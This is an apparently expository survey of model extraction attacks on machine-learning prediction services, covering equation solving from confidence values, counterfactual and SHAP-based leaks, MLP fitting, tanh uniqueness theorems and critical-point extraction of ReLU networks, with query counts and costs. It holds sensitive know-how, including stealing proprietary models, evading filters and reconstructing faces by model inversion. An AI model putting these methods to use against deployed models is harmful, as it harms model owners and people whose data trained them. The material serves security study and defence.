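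For the example model, the nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is (−0.2, 0.1), and the step from (0, 0) to that point is −0.1 times the weight vector. Like labels, the point and the direction of the step determine the boundary but not how steeply the probability rises across it. One confidence value is enough to find the steepness. The probability 0.6225 at (0, 0) corresponds to a logit of 0.5, and only $w = (2,-1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$ match both that logit and the boundary. This assumes that the decision changes at a probability of 0.5. If the attacker doesn't know the threshold, a second confidence value at a suitable input determines it.

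How much a counterfactual reveals depends on how the service measures distance. If the service adds up the absolute changes to all features, changing a single feature is always enough to reach a nearest boundary point. In the example, that point is (−0.25, 0), which shows that the first feature's weight is at least as large as the second's but leaves the direction of $w$ open. Otto and colleagues show that $d+1$ counterfactuals are then normally enough, and at most $2d-1$ are needed in an unlucky case. For robust counterfactuals, which stay valid if the input shifts slightly, their method pairs each counterfactual with a label query, which doubles the number of queries. With this distance, counterfactuals therefore require no fewer queries than the $d+1$ needed with exact confidence values, and they are mainly useful when the service returns only labels.

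These theorems assume exact nearest points and freely chosen real-valued inputs. A tool that returns approximate counterfactuals or keeps certain features fixed doesn't meet these conditions. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives similar results for decision trees and tree ensembles, which it reconstructs from optimal counterfactuals.

LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score each feature's influence on a prediction, appear to pose less of a risk. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack that uses these scores to rank features and decide which to vary next. When they replaced the ranking with a random choice, the attack did equally well on average across 30 combinations of data set and model type. For logistic regression, the SHAP ranking raised agreement slightly on one of six data sets and lowered it by more than 10 percentage points on two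 others.

LIME also returns the edges of the bins it sorts numeric features into, and these did help. On a crop data set, they raised a logistic regression copy's agreement with its target by 41 percentage points. But LIME's default edges are quantiles of its background data, and edges that the researchers computed from the attacker's own data worked just as well. LIME's edges didn't depend on the target model, unlike the bins in Amazon's service, which were part of the model.

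This result doesn't show that explanations are safe for linear models, because the attack used SHAP scores only to rank features, and their values can also supply equations. If the explainer works on the logit and treats features as independent, the exact SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - m_j)$, where $m_j$ is that feature's average in the background data. Subtracting the scores for two inputs removes $m_j$, so an attacker can recover all the weights from two explained queries that differ in every feature.

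The targets also returned full probabilities, but the copies learned from labels. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the researchers' best attack on the crop model reached 91.6% agreement. The log-ratio method needs no explanations and, given precise answers, would need eight well-chosen queries to recover a softmax regression with 7 features exactly.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations and concluded that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe. They argue that an attacker who has the explanation should be compared with the same attacker without it. By that standard, an explanation adds little risk for a logistic regression that already returns precise probabilities, because the attack is already easy. It adds much more when the service otherwise returns only a label.

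### What the attacker gains

The most direct gain from extracting a model is free predictions. Amazon didn't let model owners sell access to other users, so the person with a reason to extract a model there was its owner, who could then stop paying Amazon for each prediction. For the Adult model, extraction would have paid for itself after 1,485 predictions. On Google's service and BigML, owners could charge other users for predictions, so those users were potential attackers too.

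An attacker might also extract a model to evade it. A spammer who knows a filter's weights can calculate how much removing each word would lower a message's spam score, without sending test messages that might attract attention. But the spammer may not need the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues cite theoretical and practical work suggesting that evading a classifier is easier than extracting it.

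Extraction can also expose training data. The bin edges on Amazon revealed quantiles of the private data set. The face-recognition model that the researchers copied led to a more serious leak. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can reconstruct a recognisable face from such a model through model inversion, which means searching for the image that gets the highest probability of being a given person. Through a prediction interface, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people.

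Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model first and ran the inversion on their copy. The images were visually indistinguishable from those produced with the original. The extraction needed 41,216 queries, about 20 times fewer than direct inversion of all 40 faces. Their paper also gives 41,216 as the number of equations, but the comparison treats it as the number of queries. They estimated that direct inversion would take 16 hours, compared with less than an hour of querying and ten hours of computation for the extraction.

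The saving depends on the attacker wanting many faces. For one person, direct inversion needed half as many queries as extracting the model first, and took 24 minutes. If the service returns all 40 probabilities precisely, the log-ratio method would make extraction the smaller job even for one person, since it needs roughly 10,300 queries, about half as many as inverting a single face directly.

### When a logistic regression is worth stealing

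Many logistic regressions aren't secret. LORIS was public before anyone extracted it, and anyone can download the Adult data and train a similar model in seconds. If the attacker has comparable labelled data, training a new model may be simpler than extraction, and training leaves no record with the provider.

Retraining is a poor substitute for extraction when labels are hard to get. Someone outside a bank can write down plausible features of a loan applicant but doesn't know which past borrowers defaulted. Retraining also doesn't work for an attacker, such as a fraudster, who needs a model that closely matches the deployed one. Milli and colleagues list three reasons for a company to keep a model secret: its competitive value, the risk that people will game it, and the risk that it will leak training data. All three can apply to a model with a hundred parameters.

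There is little direct evidence of where companies do this with logistic regressions. Otto and colleagues write that financial regulation favours interpretable models such as linear regression, which supports the view that banks still use them. It doesn't show that banks hide them, although a bank can document a model for its supervisor without showing it to applicants. Zhao and colleagues say, without naming the companies or the type of model, that attackers have reconstructed financial risk models through systematic queries. Their most striking real-world example, a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, has little to do with small models of tabular data.

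## How far does equation solving get with a multilayer perceptron?

An MLP with one hidden layer ends in a softmax, so an attacker can begin in the same way as with softmax regression, by taking log-ratios of the confidence values. Write $w_k$ and $b_k$ for the incoming weights and bias of hidden neuron $k$, $v_{ik}$ for the weight from that neuron to class $i$, and $\beta_i$ for the bias of class $i$. Then

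$$ \ln\frac{p_i}{p_0} = (\beta_i-\beta_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{h}(v_{ik}-v_{0k})\,g(w_k\cdot x+b_k). $$

The attacker still knows the left-hand side exactly. But on the right, the hidden weights and biases are inside the activation function $g$, and its unknown output is multiplied by another unknown, so the equations are no longer linear.

The difficulty comes entirely from the hidden layer. If the attacker knew that layer's parameters, the rest of the network would be an ordinary softmax regression. But the hidden layer has $20 \times (105+1) = 2{,}120$ of the 2,225 parameters in the Adult (Race) network, and the output layer has only $5 \times (20+1) = 105$.

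Non-linear equations can still have an exact solution. Take a model with one input and one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$, that returns 1.3864 at $x=1$ and 2.2848 at $x=2$. Let $t = \tanh(w)$. Since $\tanh(2w) = 2t/(1+t^2)$, the ratio of the second output to the first is $2/(1+t^2)$, which gives $t = \pm 0.462$. The solutions are $w = 0.5$, $v = 3$ and $w = -0.5$, $v = -3$, which differ only by tanh's sign symmetry. No comparable formula exists for a model with 20 neurons and 105 features, so the attacker has to search for a solution numerically.

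### Fitting a copy to the answers

Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy to the target's confidence values, as they had for softmax regression. But an MLP's loss may have more than one minimum, so the search may stop at a local minimum, where the copy doesn't match the target but no small change to its weights improves the fit.

The small example shows why the guarantee fails. Both of its solutions fit the answers perfectly, so if the loss were convex, every point on the straight line between them would too. But the midpoint is $w = 0$, $v = 0$, a model that always returns zero. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so a gradient search that starts at the midpoint never moves. Symmetries rule out the convexity that makes softmax regression easy to fit, though they don't necessarily create bad local minima.

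Again not knowing how many queries they would need, the researchers tried half, one, two and five times the number of parameters on the Adult (Race) data:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on held-out data | Agreement on uniformly random inputs | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
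| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

By comparison, full agreement with the softmax model took 530 queries and about three seconds. The longest MLP runs reached the researchers' limit of 1,000 passes over the data. The run with the most queries took the least time because it converged after 490 passes.

With 1,112 queries, the copy disagreed with the target on roughly one random input in 18. A shortage of equations doesn't obviously explain this. Each answer contains four independent numbers, so the attacker had 4,448 equations, about twice the 2,204 parameters left to determine after accounting for the softmax's shift symmetry. Either the equations had more than one solution or the search stopped at a point that doesn't solve them, and the number of equations isn't enough to determine which.

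Across all the multiclass data sets, copying an MLP with 20 hidden neurons took 5,410 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement. With 54,100 queries on average, the copies agreed with their targets on every tested input. Those 54,100 queries would have cost about $27 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand. The attacker can still choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch. The attack is cheap and effective for someone who only wants free predictions.

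### Why matching labels doesn't prove recovery

Agreement on tested inputs is weaker than functional equivalence. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random inputs to estimate uniform agreement, so 99.99% agreement means about one disagreement. Even if two models agreed on all 10,000, they could still disagree on up to about 0.03% of all inputs, at 95% confidence.

Comparing confidence values would be a stricter test than comparing labels, but it could still miss errors in the weights. If a tanh neuron's output is close to 1 on every tested input, the neuron adds a nearly constant amount to the next layer. The output biases can supply that constant instead, and the neuron's incoming weights could then be almost anything. If two neurons have nearly identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights has much effect. For the MLPs, Tramèr and colleagues reported label agreement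 and did not compare the weights.

In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) did compare weights, and found that a copy can be close on average but still have large errors in individual parameters. Their target network had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. After they trained a copy on 550,000 random Gaussian inputs, its average weight error was 0.004 in the first layer and 0.003 in the second, but its worst parameter was off by 3.4.

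### When the function determines the weights

The first uniqueness theorem for tanh networks, which Sussmann proved in 1992, covers one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for networks with one input and one output. It applies to *irreducible* networks, which meet three conditions:

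- no neuron has a zero outgoing weight;
- no neuron has zero incoming weight;
- no two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same ones with both signs reversed.

Sussmann showed that a network is irreducible exactly when no smaller network computes the same function. He also showed that two irreducible networks of the same size compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping their signs turns one into the other. Farrugia-Roberts notes that his own results, which build on Sussmann's theorem, extend directly to several inputs and outputs.

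The uniqueness proof starts from two networks that compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of stretched and shifted tanh functions that equals a constant. Vlačić and Bölcskei cite a lemma of Sussmann's that this can happen only if the neurons cancel in pairs that are identical or exact negatives. Each neuron in one network must therefore have a partner in the other.

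To explain why other neurons can't cancel a neuron's contribution, Vlačić and Bölcskei extend tanh to complex inputs, where it becomes infinite at isolated points called poles. A neuron $\lambda\tanh(\omega t+\theta)$ has its poles on the vertical line with real part $-\theta/\omega$, spaced $\pi/|\omega|$ apart. If several neurons share a line, the one with the largest $|\omega|$ has the pole nearest the real axis. Only another neuron with the same $|\omega|$ and $\theta/\omega$ could cancel that pole, and irreducibility rules out such a pair. The position of a neuron's poles gives $\theta/\omega$, their spacing gives $|\omega|$, and their strength gives $\lambda/\omega$, which determines $\lambda$, $\omega$ and $\theta$ up to flipping all three signs together.

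The same theorem covers the sigmoid, because $\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$. Halving the hidden neurons' weights and biases and adjusting the next layer's bias turns any sigmoid network into a tanh network.

Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) extended uniqueness to any number of layers and showed that the function determines the architecture as well as the weights. He required all weights to be non-zero, and the biases within a layer to be non-zero and to have different absolute values. He also required that the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron never equal a fraction with a small denominator. In Vlačić and Bölcskei's statement of the condition, "small" means at most 100 times the square of the number of neurons in the receiving layer, or 40,000 for a layer of 20. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous range meet all these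 conditions with probability one. A pruned network does not meet them because some of its weights are zero, but the later theorem of Vlačić and Bölcskei covers such networks.

Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993). A second-layer neuron applies tanh to a sum of first-layer outputs. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, that sum becomes arbitrarily large, so it passes through infinitely many poles of tanh. The second-layer neuron therefore has an infinite sequence of poles converging to each first-layer pole, and third-layer poles converge to second-layer poles in the same way. The number of levels of poles gives the depth of the network. The number of sequences approaching a pole gives the number of neurons in the next layer, and the spacing along each sequence gives a weight, up to sign. The condition on ratios ensures that different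 sequences can be told apart. Without such a condition, one sequence at the odd integers and another at the even integers would look the same as a single sequence at all the integers.

This procedure is impractical as an attack because the poles lie away from the real axis, and extending measured values into the complex plane greatly magnifies any error in those values.

The theorems do establish how many weight settings are correct, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. Twenty tanh neurons can be ordered in $20!$ ways and given signs in $2^{20}$ ways. Once the attacker has fixed the softmax's shift, an irreducible network therefore has $20! \times 2^{20} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{24}$ equivalent weight settings.

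### How many exact answers are enough

In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) give the query count that Tramèr and colleagues lacked. They prove that, for a tanh network with known architecture and $P$ parameters, the exact outputs at almost every choice of $2P+1$ inputs determine the function. These outputs also determine the weights, up to reordering and sign flips of hidden neurons, provided that every hidden neuron has some non-zero incoming and outgoing weights and no two neurons in a layer are the same up to sign.

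The number $2P+1$ comes from comparing two candidate networks, which together have $2P$ parameters. Roughly speaking, the set of pairs that compute different functions loses one dimension with each input at which both networks must give the same answer, and after $2P+1$ inputs no pairs are left. The part of the theorem about the function, though not the part about the weights, also holds for other smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

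For the Adult (Race) network, setting the reference class's parameters to zero leaves $P = 2{,}204$, so 4,409 queries are enough. Tramèr and colleagues' third attempt used 4,450. If their hidden neurons were tanh or sigmoid and their inputs were generic in the theorem's sense, those answers determined the function, and the remaining 0.18% disagreement came from the search or from limited numerical precision. Fewer queries may be enough, because the bound doesn't account for the four numbers in each answer. Dividing the 2,204 parameters by four equations per query suggests a minimum of 551 queries.

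Finding the weights is a separate problem. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard methods, gradient descent and Gauss–Newton, converge to the correct weights if they start close enough to them, but the proof doesn't give a way to find such a starting point. They also show that when the answers are inexact, the copy's largest error over a bounded region is at most $(\varepsilon+\eta)/\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the answers and $\eta$ is the error in the fit. The constant $\delta$ is positive but could be tiny, and the value their proof guarantees shrinks as a network approaches redundancy, for example as two neurons become nearly identical.

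For ReLU networks, however, Grohs and Trödler cite a result that no finite set of inputs fixed in advance can distinguish all irreducible networks with one hidden layer. Two such networks may differ only in a small region between the chosen inputs, whereas a difference between two tanh networks can't be confined to one region.

### Reading the weights from derivatives

An attacker can avoid much of the search by measuring how the output changes between nearby inputs. Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use this approach for smooth activations. For a single output with outgoing weights $v_k$, the first and second derivatives of a network with one hidden layer are

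$$ \nabla f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,g'(w_k\cdot x+b_k)\,w_k, \qquad \nabla^2 f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,g''(w_k\cdot x+b_k)\,w_kw_k^{\top}. $$

The gradient of a network with one neuron points along that neuron's weight vector. With several neurons, each gradient is a mixture of weight vectors, so gradients at many inputs reveal only the space that the vectors span. If there are fewer neurons than input dimensions, the attacker can restrict all later queries to this smaller space. For the Adult network, it has 20 dimensions instead of 105.

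The attacker can separate the neurons using the Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$, the matrix of second derivatives at an input $x$. Each Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices $w_kw_k^\top$, which have rank one, meaning that all the rows of each matrix are multiples of a single vector. Hessians at enough different inputs span the space of all such sums, and the attacker looks for the rank-one matrices in that space. A matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length one, never exceeds its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two are equal only when the matrix has rank one, so the method fixes the Frobenius norm at 1 and searches for matrices with the largest possible spectral norm.

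For the Adult network, using one logit difference as the output, the attacker needs at least 20 gradients, at 106 queries each, to find the 20-dimensional space. Estimating 20 Hessians within that space, at 231 queries each, brings the total to about 6,700 queries. This total excludes the queries for the biases and the output layer, but it is comparable to the number Tramèr and colleagues used.

With two hidden layers, the Hessians also contain vectors that mix first-layer and second-layer weights. Fornasier and colleagues find all these vectors together, then assign each to a layer with a procedure they call "semi-heuristic". They fit the first-layer biases and a set of scale factors by gradient descent, and compute the second-layer weights algebraically. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and they report that extensive numerical experiments support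 the method. Grohs and Trödler cite later work on deeper smooth networks whose layers narrow towards the output.

Limited precision in the answers is a serious problem, because estimating a second derivative requires subtracting nearly equal answers and dividing by the square of the step between inputs. With a step of 0.01, rounding the answers to five decimal places can change the estimate by as much as 0.2. The method also needs a smooth activation. ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so attacks on ReLU networks instead use critical points, the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off.

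### Training copies on better queries

Goldfeder and colleagues went back to fitting a copy, but chose the queries differently. They trained several copies with the target's architecture, each from a different random start, and used gradient descent to find inputs on which the copies disagreed most. They sent those inputs to the target, added the answers to the training data, and repeated the process. Inputs on which the copies agreed would do little to show which of them were wrong.

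Replacing random Gaussian inputs with the same number of chosen queries reduced the largest parameter error from 3.4 to 0.000044. Training on the target's own 60,000 training images left an error of 1.06. The researchers say their results refute an earlier claim by Martinelli and colleagues that a copy exactly the target's size would inevitably get stuck.

They used 3.3 million queries to recover a tanh network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, or about 32 queries for each of its 101,770 parameters. After they matched the order and signs of the neurons, no parameter was off by more than $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$. They also used 3.3 million queries for tanh networks with up to four hidden layers, whose largest errors were at most $10^{-4}$, so they probably fixed the number of queries in advance rather than finding the minimum for the smallest network. Their largest target, which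 used Leaky ReLU, had 1.6 million parameters and took 5.5 million queries.

These results are much stronger than matching labels, but they assume that the attacker knows the architecture and sees the complete output. They also assume that the owner scaled the training data to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, trained the network by a gradient method, and drew the initial weights from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/(n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{out}})}$, where $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the sizes of the layers they connect. The attacker doesn't need the initial weights, the training data or the length of training.

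Goldfeder and colleagues justify these assumptions with theory suggesting that the weights of large networks move little during training. Their results partly fit this explanation. Leaky ReLU targets trained for up to 500 passes over the data took 550,000 queries, while one trained for 5,000 passes took three times as many. But starting from the right distribution doesn't put a copy close to the target's particular weights, so the convergence theorem of Grohs and Trödler doesn't explain why the method works.

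Equation solving also doesn't always work. In every reported experiment, at least two-thirds of attempts succeeded, but narrow, deep networks were harder to recover than wide ones with many more parameters, and some attempts on them failed. The attacker can recognise success without seeing the target's weights. Whenever an attempt succeeded, several copies arrived at the same weights and the fitting error fell almost to zero, and neither happened in the failed attempts.

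## How are ReLU networks recovered, layer by layer?

An attacker can recover a ReLU network without training a copy, because the network is linear within each region of its input space. Each hidden neuron either passes on its pre-activation unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches state, the output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. The slope jumps at a *critical point*, an input at which one neuron's pre-activation is zero. Every other neuron stays in the same state on both sides, so the jump depends on the weights of the neuron that switches.

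In 2020, Carlini and colleagues turned this into an attack on networks with several hidden layers. It has five steps:

1. Search along random lines for critical points.
2. Measure the jump in the gradient at each one, which gives the neuron's signature.
3. Work out each neuron's sign.
4. Remove the recovered layer by computing its outputs directly, then treat the next layer as the first.
5. When no hidden layers are left, solve for the output layer as a linear system.

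The attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. This avoids a limitation that Grohs and Trödler cite, that no set of inputs fixed in advance can distinguish all ReLU networks.

### Finding a critical point

With two input features, the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a straight line. With $d$ features, they form a flat surface of dimension $d-1$, which almost any line through the input space crosses. The attacker picks a random line and measures the output's slope along it at two points. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches on or off between the two points.

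Repeatedly halving the interval would find the critical point, but each extra binary digit of precision would take another round of queries. Carlini and colleagues instead use a shortcut they developed from an earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues. If exactly one neuron switches between the interval's endpoints, the output along the line consists of two straight segments that meet at the critical point.

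Take the neuron from the first section, with incoming weights (2, −4), bias 6 and outgoing weight 3, and suppose for now that it is the only one:

$$ f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 4x_2 + 6). $$

The attacker fixes $x_2 = 1$ and varies $x_1$. At $x_1 = -3$ the output and slope are both 0. At $x_1 = 1$ the output is 12 and the slope is 6. The lines through these two points meet at $x_1 = -1$, where the predicted output is 0, and a query at (−1, 1) confirms it. If several neurons had switched between the two points, the queried output would usually differ from the predicted one, and the attacker would split the interval and search both halves.

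### From the jump to the signature

On the active side of (−1, 1), the gradient is $3 \times (2,-4) = (6,-12)$, and on the inactive side it is zero. In a larger network, the other neurons add the same amount to both gradients, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other. The jump is therefore ±(6, −12), depending on the order of subtraction. Dividing the jump by its first entry gives the signature (1, −2).

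The attacker gets the bias from the critical point (−1, 1), where the pre-activation is zero. On the signature's scale, the bias must be $-(1 \times (-1) + (-2) \times 1) = 3$. The attacker now knows $t = x_1 - 2x_2 + 3$, which is half the true pre-activation. The missing factor of 2 doesn't matter, because of ReLU's rescaling symmetry.

In practice, Carlini and colleagues don't measure the two gradients separately. For each feature, they take a small step $\varepsilon$ in both directions from the critical point $x^*$ and compute

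$$ \frac{f(x^*+\varepsilon e_i) + f(x^*-\varepsilon e_i) - 2f(x^*)}{\varepsilon}, $$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For the example, this gives 6 for the first feature and 12 for the second. The minus sign is missing because one of the two steps always enters the active side, whichever way the weight points. To restore it, the attacker moves both features together. Weights of the same sign would give $6 + 12 = 18$, but the answer is 6, so the signs are opposite. A neuron with $d$ inputs takes about $4d$ queries in this way, two for the size of each weight and two for its sign relative to the first.

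### Which side is active?

The signature leaves the sign open, so it fits both $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. With an outgoing weight of 6, these satisfy

$$ 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) + 6t. $$

They differ by a linear function, which has no kink, so the jump is the same for both. If the network had only this neuron, the attacker could see that the output is flat on one side, but when other neurons are active, the output usually slopes on both sides.

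In the first layer, the attacker can find a neuron's sign by changing its pre-activation while keeping those of the other neurons fixed. Suppose the layer has a second neuron with signature (1, 1). The step $(\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ doesn't change that neuron's pre-activation, but it raises $t$ by 1. Starting from (−1, 1), the output rises by 6 with this step and stays the same with the opposite step. The neuron with signature (1, −2) is therefore active where $t$ is positive, so its signature already has the right sign. The test needs a step that changes only one neuron's pre-activation, so it works only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs.

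### Removing a layer

Once the signs are known, the attacker can compute the first layer's output for any input. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same steps apply to that layer, with some complications.

The random lines cross the boundaries of neurons in every layer, and the attacker can't tell at first which layer a critical point belongs to. The first-layer procedure gives the same signature for two critical points of the same first-layer neuron, but it usually gives unrelated vectors for two critical points of a deeper neuron, because a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer neuron. Carlini and colleagues therefore collect enough critical points to find each first-layer neuron at least twice, and keep the vectors that recur.

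In later layers, the attacker moves the input in many random directions, computes how the previous layer's outputs change, and solves a linear system for the target neuron's weights, because they can't change one hidden value at a time. At a typical input, about half of the previous layer's neurons are off, so the system doesn't determine the weights attached to them. Each critical point therefore gives only a partial signature.

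The attacker merges partial signatures that agree up to a constant factor on the entries they share. Suppose one critical point gives (1, −2, ?, 3) and another gives (?, 4, 5, −6). The second and fourth entries both differ by a factor of −2, so the two vectors probably belong to the same neuron. Dividing the second vector by −2 supplies the missing entry, and the merged signature is (1, −2, −2.5, 3).

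Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. So before they remove a layer, they use its approximate weights to predict more critical points for each neuron and search nearby for the true ones. They then solve for the weights again, using the fact that the neuron's pre-activation is zero at all of these points. This roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

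The output layer has no activation function, so the attacker can recover it by ordinary linear regression on the hidden values, which they can now compute. The answers to earlier queries provide enough data for the regression.

### The 2020 results and their cost

Carlini and colleagues extracted six kinds of network using only queries and knowledge of the architecture. In the table, 784–128–1 means 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output.

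| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 2,966,000 | 30 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 10–20–20–1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

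(For the fourth network, the paper gives 420 parameters, but its layer sizes imply 620 weights.)

Recovering the 784–128–1 network took less than an hour, and no weight was off by more than about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The attack of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer queries on the same network, about 1.2 million, but left output errors of up to 34. On the deeper 10–10–10–1 network, the earlier method from *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, by Rolnick and Kording, needed 4.2 million queries, 64 times as many as the new method. It failed in all ten attempts on the 10–20–20–1 network.

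Recovering a logistic regression takes one query per parameter, and a softmax regression with five classes takes one query per five parameters. These ReLU networks take between 24 and 312 queries per weight. The small ones need the most queries per weight, probably because each critical point takes a similar effort to find but reveals fewer weights. At $0.50 per thousand queries, the price that Tramèr and colleagues used, the 784–128–1 network would cost about $1,500, compared with less than $0.10 for their logistic regressions. The attacker also has to send the queries in many rounds, since the search for critical points depends on earlier answers.

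Using critical points doesn't clearly take fewer queries than fitting a copy, either. Goldfeder and colleagues used about 32 queries per parameter on a tanh network of nearly the same size. But their largest parameter error was $6 \times 10^{-5}$, more than 10,000 times the error Carlini and colleagues report.

### Why signs are harder in deeper layers

The sign test in the example relied on moving one neuron while holding the rest of its layer still. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) explain that this stops working because a small change to the input can't pass through a neuron that is off. Each layer may therefore reduce the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the next layer.

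They measured the loss of independent directions in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and 1,249,802 parameters. On average, small input changes could move the first layer's outputs in 127 independent directions and the second layer's in 80. From the fourth layer on, the number settled at 68. With 68 directions, an attacker generally can't move one of 256 neurons while keeping the other 255 fixed. Larger steps don't help, because they switch other neurons on or off.

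As a fallback, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in the layer. For each combination, they computed the layer's outputs at many critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. With the right combination, some set of weights and a bias makes that neuron's pre-activation zero at all of these points, while with a wrong one, almost certainly none does. Testing more combinations needs no new queries, but the number of combinations doubles with every neuron, reaching about a million for 20 neurons and about $10^{77}$ for 256. In the networks they extracted, no hidden layer after the first had more than 20 neurons.

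### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this exhaustive search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

For the first two hidden layers, the attacker finds all the signs in a layer by solving one system of equations. The attacker moves the input in 256 independent directions and solves for each neuron's effect on the output. A neuron with no effect is off. The attacker compares each neuron's on/off state with the sign of its pre-activation, computed from the signature, to see whether the signature needs to be reversed. This takes 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. The method works in the second layer because the attacker can choose an input at which every first-layer neuron is on, so no directions are lost.

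The last hidden layer allows a different shortcut because its outgoing weights are the same at every input, and the attacker can compute them from the size of the jumps. In the example, the neuron must contribute either $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ or $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ to every output. Each query gives a linear equation in these unknown choices, and solving the equations took about 189 seconds for the 256 neurons.

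For the layers in between, they developed the "neuron wiggle". At a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker chooses the small input change that moves this neuron's pre-activation the most, then compares the output changes in that direction and the opposite one. The target contributes $s$ on its active side and nothing on the other, while the remaining neurons contribute $r$ on the active side and $-r$ on the other. The attacker guesses that the side with the larger output change is the active one, which is correct if $|s+r| > |r|$. For example, if $s = 6$, the guess is right when $r = 1$, because the changes have sizes 7 and 1, but wrong when $r = -4$, because the sizes are 2 and 4.

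Because $r$ and $s$ vary between critical points, the attacker repeats the test at 200 of them and takes a majority vote. In the third to seventh layers of the CIFAR-10 network, the vote gave the right sign for all but three of 1,280 neurons. All three errors were in the seventh layer and came from narrow majorities. The researchers expected testing more critical points to correct them.

The total time given in the paper's abstract, 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, is an estimate that assumes one core per neuron. The wiggle took an average of 234 seconds per neuron, so testing the neurons in the five middle layers one at a time would take about 83 hours.

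The researchers removed the exponential search for signs, but they assumed that the attacker already had every signature, so they didn't extract the 1.2-million-parameter network from queries alone.

### What stopped extraction at the third layer

Signature recovery turned out to be the harder obstacle in practice. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Foerster and colleagues (2024) implemented and benchmarked both halves of the attack. They ran it for more than 36 hours on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons without recovering the fourth layer. They also found that, for many neurons, testing more critical points didn't widen a narrow majority, contrary to what Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected. They went back to exhaustive search for neurons with less than 75% agreement.

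Liu and colleagues identified two reasons why signature recovery fails in deeper layers. One is the same loss of directions that makes signs difficult to recover. If only two neurons in an earlier layer are on at a critical point, the attacker can vary the inputs to later layers in at most two independent directions. That isn't enough to determine a neuron's weights on three active neurons, so the linear system has many solutions. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution.

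They solve this by keeping all the solutions and comparing them between critical points. If two critical points belong to the same neuron, its true weights must appear in both sets of solutions, up to a factor. Intersecting the sets narrows the possibilities, often to a single signature. This made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

The other reason is that recurring vectors can come from the wrong layer. Liu and colleagues show that two critical points of a deeper neuron give matching results whenever the same neurons are on in all the layers between the target layer and that neuron. Carlini and colleagues had thought such matches extremely unlikely. When one occurs, the attacker adds a nonexistent neuron to the reconstructed target layer.

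To detect these cases, they follow the boundary implied by a candidate signature and query the target at points where the boundary should continue. If the boundary bends where no recovered neuron switches, an unrecovered neuron must have bent it, so the candidate is in a deeper layer. They also discard signatures that few critical points support. The problem is much smaller in wide networks. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points gave 189 signatures with at least three supporting points, and three were false. At least 70 of the layer's 256 neurons had no such signature.

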